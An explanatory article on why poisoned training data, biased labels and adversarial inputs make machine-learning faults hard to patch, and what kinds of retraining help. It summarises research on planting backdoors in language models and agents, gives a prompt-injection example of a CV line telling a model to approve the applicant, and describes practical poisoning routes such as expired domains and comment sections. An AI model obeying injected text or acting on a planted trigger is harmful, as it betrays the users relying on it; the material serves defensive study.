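# Why poisoned data and adversarial inputs make AI failures hard to patch, and when retraining is the remedy

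## What a patch is, and why a trained model has no obvious place to put one

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. Programmers write a training procedure and choose the data, and the procedure sets the model's weights, the numbers (millions in an image classifier, billions in a large language model) that turn an input into an output. Such a model can fail because somebody tampered with the examples, because the examples were skewed from the start, or because somebody found an input that an apparently sound model gets wrong. Programmers usually fix a fault in ordinary software with a patch, a small change that removes the fault and leaves other behaviour alone. Many people think the only way to fix a trained model is to retrain it. Whether they are right depends on the kind of fault and on what "retrain" means, and understanding either requires knowing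 how the weights got their values.

### How training sets the weights

Training repeats one short cycle. The model makes a prediction on an example, the procedure measures how far the prediction lies from the correct answer, and it then moves every weight a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller. The measure of error has the name loss, written L. For each weight w the rule is

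w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, and η is a small step size.

A simple spam filter might have only two weights, one for the word "invoice" and one for the word "meeting". It scores a message by adding up the weights of the words it finds, and a score near 1 means spam. Both weights start at 0. The first training message contains both words and is labeled "spam", so the filter scores it 0 instead of 1, and the squared error is 1. With a step size of 0.1, the rule raises both weights to 0.2. The same message now scores 0.4, and the squared error drops to 0.36.

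The update raised the weight for "meeting" by as much as the weight for "invoice", the suspicious word, because both appeared in the message. If the next message contains only "meeting" and is labelled "legitimate", its score of 0.2 is too high, and the rule lowers the weight for "meeting" to 0.16. Over thousands of messages, the weights for harmless words drift back towards zero, provided the data includes enough legitimate mail containing them.

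A neural network applies the same rule to all its weights at once, but arranges them in layers, with each layer working on the results of the one before. Each weight plays a small part in scoring messages about meetings, invoices and everything else, so no single weight corresponds to the word "meeting".

Large models are trained in two phases, pretraining and fine-tuning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes pretraining as learning general patterns from vast amounts of unlabelled data. A language model does this by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text that the developer has mostly collected from the internet. The taxonomy cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use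 of its computing budget. Fine-tuning continues training the pretrained weights on a much smaller dataset chosen for a purpose, such as example answers that people have written for a chat assistant.

Different organisations often do the pretraining and the fine-tuning. A hospital that fine-tunes a model from elsewhere has a few thousand records of its own, but usually has neither the pretraining data nor the money to repeat the pretraining. If the fault came from the pretraining data, the people who discover it may not have access to the data that caused it.

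### What a software patch depends on

NIST's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) defines patching as applying a change to installed software that corrects a security or functionality problem or adds a capability. An organisation can also respond to a flaw by putting a firewall in front of the vulnerable program, switching off the affected feature, uninstalling the program, buying insurance or accepting the risk. But according to the guide, only a patch, update or upgrade can eliminate the vulnerability completely without removing functionality. A patch may arrive months after the flaw becomes public, and software that the vendor has stopped supporting never gets one.

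An injection bug in a database query is about as clean a case as software offers. Suppose a website looks up customers in SQL, the standard language for database commands, and builds each command by gluing in whatever the visitor typed:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '[typed text]'`

A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` makes the condition true for every row, so the database returns every customer. This works because the developer mixed database commands with data from the user, as the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI explain in *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024). A parameterised query prevents this by sending the database the command with a blank in it and supplying the typed text separately, as a value. MySQL, a widely used database system, has supported this since 2004. The two agencies warn against relying on cleaning up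 suspicious input instead, because attackers often get round it.

Dark Reading's *CISA Seeks to Curtail 'Unforgivable' SQL Injection Defects* reports that the agencies wrote their alert after a defect of this kind in MOVEit, a file-transfer product. The vendor, Progress, issued patches for three critical vulnerabilities between 31 May and 15 June 2023. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) cites a count by the security company Emsisoft, which found that attacks on MOVEit affected 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people. Patches correct the program but don't undo earlier harm, so these did nothing for data that the attackers had already taken.

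Still, the program was fixable, for four reasons. Developers could locate the cause in the code that built the command. They could change that code without changing the rest of the product. They could confirm by reasoning, as well as by testing inputs, that the fault was gone, since a database that receives the typed text only as a value cannot execute it, whatever the text is. And the vendor could send the same corrected code to every customer.

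### The same four conditions in a trained model

In 2008 researchers showed how an attacker could degrade a spam filter by sending spam padded with long runs of words from legitimate mail. Vassilev and colleagues list this among the earliest poisoning attacks. The filters in the 2008 work used word statistics rather than the step-by-step rule above, but they too learned to treat ordinary words such as "meeting" as signs of spam, and so they blocked legitimate mail. The training code contained no error, and the labels were correct, since the padded messages really were spam.

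A very small model can have a place for a patch. If it has one weight per word, an engineer could find the weight for "meeting" and set it to zero. A deep network has no single weight to fix, because a wrong association is spread across a great many weights as slight changes in each. The code that uses those weights also produces all the correct answers. Locating the cause therefore means going back to the data, which may be enormous or may belong to someone else.

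A local change is hard for the same reason. The weights that encode what the model wrongly learned about "meeting" also encode what it correctly learned about other messages, so reducing them disturbs both. Repair is still possible. Vassilev and colleagues list pruning (cutting out parts of the network) and fine-tuning among the ways to clean a model once a defender has detected a backdoor, but neither gives the assurance that correcting a line of SQL does.

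Of the four conditions, the test may be the most serious one to lack. An engineer can send the repaired filter ten thousand messages about meetings, but the results show only how it treats those messages. The separation of command and value covers every string a visitor might type, whereas no argument from the structure of the weights covers the messages the engineer didn't test. According to the NIST taxonomy, the machine-learning algorithms in wide use have no information-theoretic security proofs, the kind on which much of modern cryptography rests, and developers have adopted many defences because they appear to work in practice.

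A model comes closest to meeting the distribution condition. A company that runs its model as an online service can swap the weights once, and every user gets the new version. But the swap doesn't fix copies that other people have downloaded and fine-tuned. Each of those copies now has its own weights, so its owner would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected base model.

Governments nonetheless use the vocabulary of patching for AI. DSIT, the British science and technology department, published its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) as the basis for an international standard. According to Burges Salmon's *The Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, the eleventh principle says developers should supply security updates and patches, and have contingency plans for when they cannot provide an update. The law firm Ashurst notes that developers should also treat a major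 update as a new version and test it before it goes live. This is routine for the ordinary software around a model, but for the weights the testing provision is more realistic than the one on patches, because changing the weights can alter behaviour unrelated to the fault.

Language models also have a fault that resembles the database bug. Suppose a recruiter's system tells a model to score a CV and then appends the CV, in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve the application. The model may obey that line. This is called prompt injection, and Vassilev and colleagues trace it to a flaw similar to the one behind SQL injection, in which instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C accepts the resemblance but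 considers the comparison dangerous. A database treats commands and values differently, so a developer can enforce the boundary between them. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, so it has no such boundary to enforce. Training can teach a model to give priority to instructions, but the underlying system still lacks the distinction. He expects that developers may never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and advises them to restrict what the surrounding system can do. If he is right, more training makes this failure less likely but does not eliminate it.

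### Who causes the fault, and when

The current NIST taxonomy, published in March 2025, sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attacker acts, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. The stage matters most to someone repairing a model because it determines whether the fault is in the weights.

In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters training examples before or during training. The goal may be to make the model worse at everything, to change its answer on a few chosen inputs, or to plant a backdoor, a learned misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In a related attack, model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the weights instead of the data, for instance in a pretrained model offered for download. If the data was clean, training a new model on the same data removes the tampering.

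An attacker uses an adversarial input after training, leaving the model's weights unchanged and crafting the input to make the model fail. Researchers did this when they put black and white stickers on road signs to mislead an image classifier. Prompt injection also happens after training. A backdoor requires the attacker to act both during and after training, first corrupting the training and then placing the trigger in an input once the model is in use.

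Bias, like poisoning, gets into the data before training, but nobody intends it. The people who collected or labelled the examples left out some group, copied an old prejudice into the labels or kept outdated records. The standard taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, doesn't cover biased data because it excludes flaws that arise without an adversary. Training adjusts the weights in the same way for a planted example and an honest mistake, but the repair can be quite different. A defender could in principle find and delete poisoned examples. Deletion doesn't help when a biased data set is missing examples, so somebody has to collect more.

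### What people mean by retraining

Engineers use the one word for three operations, which differ mainly in the weights they start from.

Fine-tuning keeps the faulty weights and trains them further on a smaller set of good examples. It takes the least compute of the three and is the one downstream users are most often able to do. It also gives the weakest assurance, because the new examples may not change the weights enough to remove the fault, and researchers have found backdoors that survive it.

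To resume from a checkpoint, the developer goes back to a copy of the weights saved earlier in the training run and continues training on corrected data. This removes the influence of the bad examples entirely if the developer saved the copy before the model trained on any of them. If the bad examples were all in the fine-tuning set, the pretrained model is a clean checkpoint, and the developer only has to repeat the fine-tuning. If they were scattered through the pretraining data, the model may have trained on some of them in the first hours, in which case the developer has to restart training from the beginning.

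Training from scratch discards the old weights. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, call the full training set D and the examples to remove the forget set, D_u. The new model is trained only on the remaining data, D_r = D \ D_u. This is their standard for judging every method that uses less computation to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data, but the computation it requires can make it impractical for large models or data sets. Its guarantee also covers only D_u. If a defender has found 60 of 100 poisoned examples, the other 40 are still in D_r, and the new model learns from them as the old one did.

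The claim that retraining is the only remedy can mean at least three things. It can mean that the weights must change somehow, which a round of fine-tuning would satisfy whether or not it removed the fault. It can mean going back to a clean checkpoint, which is possible only if the team saved one and knows which data came after it. Or it can mean training a new model from scratch, which could lead a team to repeat pretraining to remove a fault introduced by the last few thousand examples. None of these readings fits adversarial inputs well, because there may be no bad example to remove. A new model trained on the same clean data will usually have similar weaknesses. Retraining helps only if the developer changes what goes into training, for example by adding adversarial inputs with their correct answers.

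## How poisoned and biased training data changes a model

When a fault comes from the training data, the repair depends on how the data changed the weights and how long the change lasts. A few hundred documents in an enormous dataset can plant a backdoor, but making a model worse at everything takes a much larger share of the data. Biased data can do serious harm without an attacker, and collecting more data with the same bias won't correct it.

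### What poisoning attacks do

An attacker who wants to lower a model's accuracy across the board has to outweigh the clean examples, which keep pulling the weights back towards good predictions. The damage therefore depends on the share of the data that is bad. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured it by training language models on partly corrupted text and comparing each with a clean model of the same design. They used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as unsure of the next token as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely ones. If ε is the poisoned share of the text, the damage is

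Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

and it roughly followed the curve Δ ≈ C · ε^a. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

That is odd, because simple theory predicts an exponent of 2. Training on clean data leaves the weights near a minimum of the loss, where a small change to the weights raises the loss roughly in proportion to the square of the change. If the poison shifts the weights by an amount proportional to ε, halving the poison should cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues prove this when everything varies smoothly, so a fractional exponent means that something in real training does not vary smoothly. Their simplified model produces a fractional exponent when rare, extreme examples carry much of the signal in the data, but they offer this as a hypothesis about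 language models. Whatever the exponent, filtering out part of this kind of poison before training avoids part of the damage.

A targeted attack changes a model's answers on one input or subject and leaves nearly all its other answers unchanged. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, and trained an image model on the result. The replaced images made up 0.00025% of the collection. Attempts to make the model give a particular image a wrong label chosen by the researchers succeeded 60% of the time, and attempts to make a safety filter classify a particular image as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time.

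Poisoning can also target a model's opinions. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) added text that favoured one of two competitors, such as Citroën over Renault, to the pretraining data of small language models. When 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion weights gave the favoured company the higher probability in 71.5% of test comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model of the same size. An ordinary question about cars brings out the effect without a trigger.

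A backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted one in models that they then trained as agents, programs that carry out commands on a user's computer. Poison made up 0.1% of the 100 billion pretraining tokens, and all the later training data was clean. The trigger was a company name in a file path, which a user might type without any help from the attacker. The largest model, with 4 billion weights, was given 32 tries at each prompt containing the trigger and issued the attacker's command at least once on 92.7% of those prompts. It never issued the command on a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger. After pretraining, the poisoned models of this size averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%, so checking only for lost ability would not have revealed the backdoor.

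### Wrong labels and right ones

The crudest poison carries a false label. An attacker might add photographs of stop signs with a yellow sticker on them and label them as speed-limit signs, so that the model learns to associate the sticker with speed limits. Anyone who looks at one of these pictures can see that the label is wrong. An attacker can also use correctly labelled pictures, altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to teach the model a pattern that the attacker can exploit later. The padded spam in the 2008 attack was also correctly labelled poison.

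According to Carlini and colleagues, early attackers often needed this kind of stealth because they targeted data sets that people had checked by hand. Attackers on web-scale data can do without it because nobody looks at each of 400 million images. In the LAION experiment, the researchers assumed an attacker who could change the images but not the captions, which left mismatches that a person could have noticed by comparing the two.

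Pretraining text for a language model has no separate labels, because the correct answer at each point is the next token in the document. A team that has deleted every example with a wrong label therefore can't assume it has deleted the poison. Hu and colleagues compared poison laid out like chat transcripts with poison written as ordinary prose. With the file-path trigger, the prose reached 92.7% and the transcripts reached 3.2%. A filter that looks for chat formatting would catch the transcripts but miss the more effective prose.

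### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

Earlier work on pretraining assumed that the attacker controls some percentage of the data, often 0.1%. Large models looked safer under that assumption, since 0.1% of a huge data set is more text than most attackers could plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean data.

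The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, each on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the most from a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. The eight combinations of model size and data ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and repeated every version with three different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

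The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. Text was visibly broken when the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

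The timing supports this too. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published charts of when the models begin to produce gibberish. With 500 poisoned documents, models of all sizes tested do so after 20% to 25% of training, when each has trained on 100 to 125 of those documents. With 250, the three larger models do so around the middle of training, again after somewhat more than 100 poisoned documents, while the smallest needs closer to 190.

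Souly and colleagues then tested a different backdoor, a trigger that made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. They also took published checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through training, from halfway and from just before the end, and trained each on the same poisoned batches at the same step size. All three had learned the backdoor after four batches, so the amount of clean text a model had already trained on made no visible difference.

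Fine-tuning gave much the same result. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, so that a trigger made it answer harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples they needed. They repeated both this experiment and the switch to German on GPT-3.5-turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. For the German backdoor, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the data set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. In the curves they fitted to the fine-tuning results, the required number does grow slightly with the data set's size, roughly as the logarithm of its logarithm, which is why the paper's title includes "near-constant".

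250 documents may not be enough for every backdoor. Gibberish is easy to teach, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The agent experiments suggest that harder behaviours need far more documents. When Hu and colleagues used a rare string as the trigger and poisoned 0.1% of the data, about 500,000 documents, the model produced the attacker's command on 20.0% of prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, it did so on 1.4%, in a single training run. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Hu and colleagues measured success after all the later clean training and Souly and colleagues measured it during pretraining, but the gap is very large.

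### Why the count can matter more than the share

A small calculation shows how this can happen. It is an illustration with invented numbers, using logistic regression, one of the simplest models that learn from examples. Suppose a mail filter computes the probability p that a message is legitimate:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_t x_t

Each x is 1 if a certain word appears in the message and 0 if it doesn't, and b is a constant that training also sets. The last term belongs to the trigger, a nonsense word that no clean message contains. Let y be the correct answer, 1 for legitimate mail and 0 for spam. With the usual loss for logistic regression, the rate of change for any word's weight is

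∂L/∂w = (p − y) · x

In every clean message the trigger's x is 0, so this product is 0 however wrong the prediction is. Ten clean messages or ten billion leave w_t exactly where it was. The attacker sends spam that contains the trigger and gets it labelled as legitimate. If the procedure averages over batches of B messages with step size η, each poisoned message raises the trigger's weight by

(η / B) · (1 − p)

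If the weight starts at 0, after one pass over data with k poisoned messages it equals η/B times the sum of the errors on those k messages. The formula doesn't include the total number of messages.

Suppose that η = 1 and B = 10, that the other words in the attacker's spam give z = −4 (a 1.8% chance of being legitimate), and that the clean mail keeps those words' weights fixed. The first poisoned message raises the trigger's weight by about 0.098. After about 50 messages the weight reaches 4, which cancels out the other words, and the filter rates the spam as 50% likely to be legitimate. Reaching 88% takes about 130 messages in total, because the steps shrink as the error does. Fifty messages give the trigger the same weight in a data set of 10,000, where they make up 0.5% of the data, as in one of 10 million, where they make up 0.0005%.

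This depends on how the filter is trained. In a second pass over the data, the filter would train on each poisoned message again. If the step size falls during training, as it often does, poisoned messages that come late change the weights less. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Each clean batch would then shrink the trigger's weight, so the size of the data set would matter after all.

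### Why real networks behave differently

Clean data can weaken a backdoor in a deep network, though it never could in the mail filter. No weight in the network is used only for the trigger, and pieces of the trigger also appear in other words. Training on clean text adjusts the weights that the trigger shares with those words, which changes the trigger's effect even if the trigger never appears in the text.

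Souly and colleagues' results differ from the filter in two ways. A larger step size reduced the number of poisoned examples needed, as the formula predicts, but a sixteenfold increase on GPT-3.5-turbo reduced it only from 90 to 20, while a proportional drop would have been to about 6. Putting more poisoned examples in each batch also made each one less effective, whereas in the filter the grouping would hardly matter. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data.

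The order of the training data also mattered. In the Llama experiments, poison worked best when spread evenly through the data, and mostly failed when placed entirely at the start because training on the later clean examples weakened the backdoor. Yet 20 poisoned examples at the start could still leave some backdoor behavior, while 20 placed after the clean examples could not produce any. The researchers had no good explanation for this, but they guess that training on clean examples first changes the weights in a way that makes the backdoor harder to learn.

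Clean data can even strengthen poison. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that models were more likely to adopt a persona hidden in their fine-tuning data when the poison was diluted. The persona rate averaged at most 4.9% both when there was no poison and when poison made up 60% or more of the data. In sets of 5,000 examples with 200 poisoned ones, models learned the trait when the clean examples were of the same kind as the poison, but almost never when they were general instructions. This could not happen in the mail filter, where clean messages have no effect on the trigger. The number of poisoned examples is therefore a good guide for the simple backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested, but a poor one for some other poisons.

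### Whether the backdoor is permanent

The backdoor in the 250-document result weakened with further training on clean data, although popular accounts often call it permanent. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack success rate slowly fell. In one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop took longer than the one before. The speed also depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, although every version started with a success rate of almost 100%. In the Llama experiments, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples brought the rate close to zero.

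The researchers also ran a small imitation of safety training on the German backdoor, using German questions with English answers. On GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%, and similar training reduced it nearly to zero on Pythia. This is encouraging but easy to overrate, because the examples targeted the exact behaviour the backdoor produced, which a defender usually doesn't know. Souly and colleagues say they did not assess whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

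Hu and colleagues did test a full series of such stages, on smaller models, and their file-path backdoor survived. The backdoor's success rate was low right after pretraining, because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which agents receive tasks. The rate was 92.0% after clean fine-tuning had taught the format, and 92.7% after the last stage. A team that tested only the pretrained model could therefore have missed the backdoor. Larger models also retained it better, with a final success rate of 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

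Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for their planted opinions, with fine-tuning removing more of the bias from the larger model. In a model with 65 million weights, fine-tuning cut the preference for the favoured company from 18.6 percentage points above the clean model's to 7.4 points above. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, the gap fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. The two teams may disagree because they planted different things and measured them differently, and both used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Their results, along with the backdoors that other researchers have seen survive safety training, mean that ordinary later training sometimes cleans a model but can't be relied on to do so.

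### How poison gets into data from the web

Poisoning works only if an attacker can get malicious data into the training set. Carlini and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that hundreds of papers had assumed this was possible, and they tested whether it was. Large image data sets such as LAION-400M are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, so everyone who uses them has to download the pictures from the original sites, sometimes years later. In the meantime, some of those sites' domain names expire, and anyone can buy an expired domain and put different pictures at the old addresses.

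The researchers estimated that they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or of a similar data set, COYO-700M, for $60. They bought a few of the expired domains for each of ten data sets and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of a picture. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also checked two of the data sets for existing attacks by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found no evidence of an attack. The closest match was a domain whose new owner was showing advertisements.

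Wikipedia is open to a different attack. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train models on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and the snapshot process copies articles on a predictable schedule. If somebody vandalises an article just before it is copied, the damage stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer quickly repairs the live page.

The researchers recommended that data sets include a cryptographic hash for each file, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if the file changes. Six of the ten data sets adopted the checks, but three released after the paper first appeared came without hashes. The checks also reject harmless changes, such as when a picture's owner resizes it. And they can't detect a file that was poisoned before the compiler collected it, because they only confirm that the file hasn't changed since then.

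Since then, attention has moved to pages that anyone can write on. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text left in a public comment section would end up in a language model's training data. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and replaced real comments in the stored copies with their own text. About 3.4% of the pages had comments. Of the comments on those pages, 71.9% survived the step that extracts plain text from a page, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that 0.13% of pages would carry a planted comment into the training data.

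For comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open data set whose filters the researchers used. They estimate that an attacker would have to comment on between 100,000 and 1 million pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the final data, which automated software can do. Advertisements wouldn't work, because their content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers save. The estimate is based on one set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. Some developers also have a language model rewrite their web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish poison of the kind Souly and colleagues used, but about two thirds of the planted claims remained.

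### Bias without an attacker

Training minimises the average error over all the examples, so a group that supplies few of them has little influence on the weights. If group B makes up a share q of the data and group A the rest, the average loss is

L = (1 − q) · L_A + q · L_B

Suppose, again with invented figures, that q is 5% and the model gets 2% of cases wrong in group A and 20% in group B. Its overall error rate is 2.9%, which looks respectable. Halving the errors in group B would lower the overall rate by only half a percentage point. If the weight changes needed to do that raised group A's error rate by 0.6 points, the overall rate would get worse, and training would push the weights the other way.

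Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe facial recognition systems, increasingly used by police, that do worse on the faces of women and minorities. *Digital health promotion* (2021) mentions cardiovascular trials that enrolled more men than women. A developer can give each example from the smaller group more weight in training, which requires no new data. But if the group has only a handful of examples, the model depends more heavily on those few and still can't learn what they don't show.

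A model can also learn the wrong thing from a data set that represents everyone fairly, if the label measures something other than what the users care about. The best-known case is a commercial system that American health providers used to select patients with complex needs for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The system predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and its users treated the prediction as a measure of how ill the patient was. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. The researchers calculated that correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

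Two equally ill patients might each need $10,000 of care a year, but one gets all of it and the other gets only $7,000 worth because the nearest clinic is far away. A model that predicts costs perfectly gives the second patient a lower score, and a programme that admits people with predicted costs above $8,000 turns that patient away. More records or a better network wouldn't help, since the prediction is already exact. Something close to this happened in the real case. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025), the models predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients.

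So retraining on the same records with the same label would have reproduced the fault, and the developers had to change what the model predicted. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) notes that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a fairer and more accurate algorithm, but cautioned that they had studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) records that their sample was 49,618 primary care patients, of whom 6,079 were Black. The often-repeated figure of 200 million people a year is an industry estimate for all tools of this type, not for this system alone.

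Later researchers have studied how to choose a better target before building the whole model. The 2025 study took a balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, and compared three possible labels: total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions. It concludes that a sample of this size is enough to identify the least biased of the three. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines how the choice of risk factors affects which patients a model identifies when its label is biased. Even a better label can keep some of the bias. A count of chronic conditions is closer to medical need than costs are, but a doctor has to see a patient before recording a diagnosis, and patients with poor access to care see doctors less often.

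## Why adversarial inputs succeed, and why fixing one leaves others

A model can fail badly even if nobody tampered with its training data and the data represents everyone fairly. Much of the research on such failures uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, lists a network with ordinary training that classifies 94.78% of the test photographs correctly. When an attacker may change every colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, which people usually don't notice, the network's accuracy falls to 0.0%. Its developers have no poisoned examples to delete, so to find what else might help, they need to understand why such small changes have so large an effect. Researchers have explained this in different ways.

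### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the effect is mostly a matter of addition. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a very simple classifier tells cats from dogs by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results:

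score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂

A positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". Suppose also that every weight has a size of 0.01, and that some are positive and some negative. An attacker who knows the weights raises each colour value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers each one that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every change then pushes the score upwards, and together they move it by

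3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

A photograph of a dog that scored −0.5 now scores 0.46, so the classifier labels it a cat. No single change contributed more than about 0.0003.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, because about half of them push the score up and half push it down. They typically move it by only

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

which is 55 times less. That is why a classifier can cope with a grainy photograph and still fail on a crafted one that looks cleaner. The gap also widens with the size of the image. If the weights stay the same size, four times as many colour values make the crafted shift four times as large but only double the random one.

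Goodfellow and colleagues found the same contrast in experiments with handwritten digits. A simple classifier that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% got 99% of the crafted digits wrong. An unprotected neural network misclassified 89.4% of crafted digits. Adding random noise to its training images barely changed that, with error rates of 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the type of noise, while training on crafted digits with their correct labels cut the error rate to 17.9%. Testing a model with random noise therefore tells a team very little about how it would do against an attacker.

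A deep network does more than add up its inputs, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that its usual components behave almost linearly because developers choose them to be easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on networks whose output consists of many linear pieces joined together. The original image and its crafted version lay on different pieces, and the output bent more often along the crafted direction than along a random one. This counts against the strict form of the explanation, in which a simple sum accounts for a deep network's failures by itself. Small changes could still add up across several pieces if their slopes mostly agree.

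If near-linearity is the cause, developers have to change the model or its training. They could choose less linear components, which are harder to train, or add adversarial inputs to the training data. Unlike a linear classifier, a deep network can in principle keep its score steady around every training image and still give different images different answers, but ordinary training doesn't require this.

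### Patterns that predict well and break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put the cause in the data. They call any number that one can compute from an image a feature, for instance a measure of how furry the animal looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

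E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

where E stands for the average over the data. It is robust if it still agrees after an attacker has made the most damaging change δ that the rules permit:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

Some features help a model predict the correct label but become misleading when an attacker makes small changes to the input. Ordinary training rewards a model only for predicting the label, so the model uses these fragile features as readily as robust ones.

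Suppose the shape of an animal's ears identifies it correctly in 90% of photographs, and a faint texture that people can't see does so in 95%. A classifier that follows the texture is right 95% of the time, but an attacker who can reverse the texture in any photograph can reduce its accuracy to zero. A classifier that follows the ears is right 90% of the time with or without this attack. Ordinary training favors the texture because it measures accuracy on unaltered photographs.

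To find out whether such textures exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person. They might slightly alter a photograph of a dog until an ordinary classifier classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". They did this with the whole training set, choosing the new labels at random in one version. A new network trained on these images did well when tested on unaltered photographs with correct labels. Because the alterations were almost the only connection between the training images and their labels, the alterations must have contained patterns that real cats also have.

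They also used a network that had been through adversarial training to rebuild the training photographs, keeping only the features that this network relied on. A new network with ordinary training on the rebuilt photographs had good accuracy both with and without an attack. When they rebuilt the photographs using an ordinary network instead, the new one did well on unaltered images but had almost no resistance to attack.

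These results help explain why an input crafted for one model often fools another trained separately by somebody else, since both have probably learned the same fragile patterns. A new model trained on the same data would learn them again, and removing wrong labels wouldn't help, because the labels are right and the patterns are real. Developers have to remove the fragile patterns from the data or penalise the model for using them.

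Ilyas and colleagues don't claim to have found the only cause, and they mention that Nakkiran constructed adversarial inputs that don't exploit useful features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile features are useful, since Ilyas and colleagues extracted them from supervised models, which learn from labelled examples.

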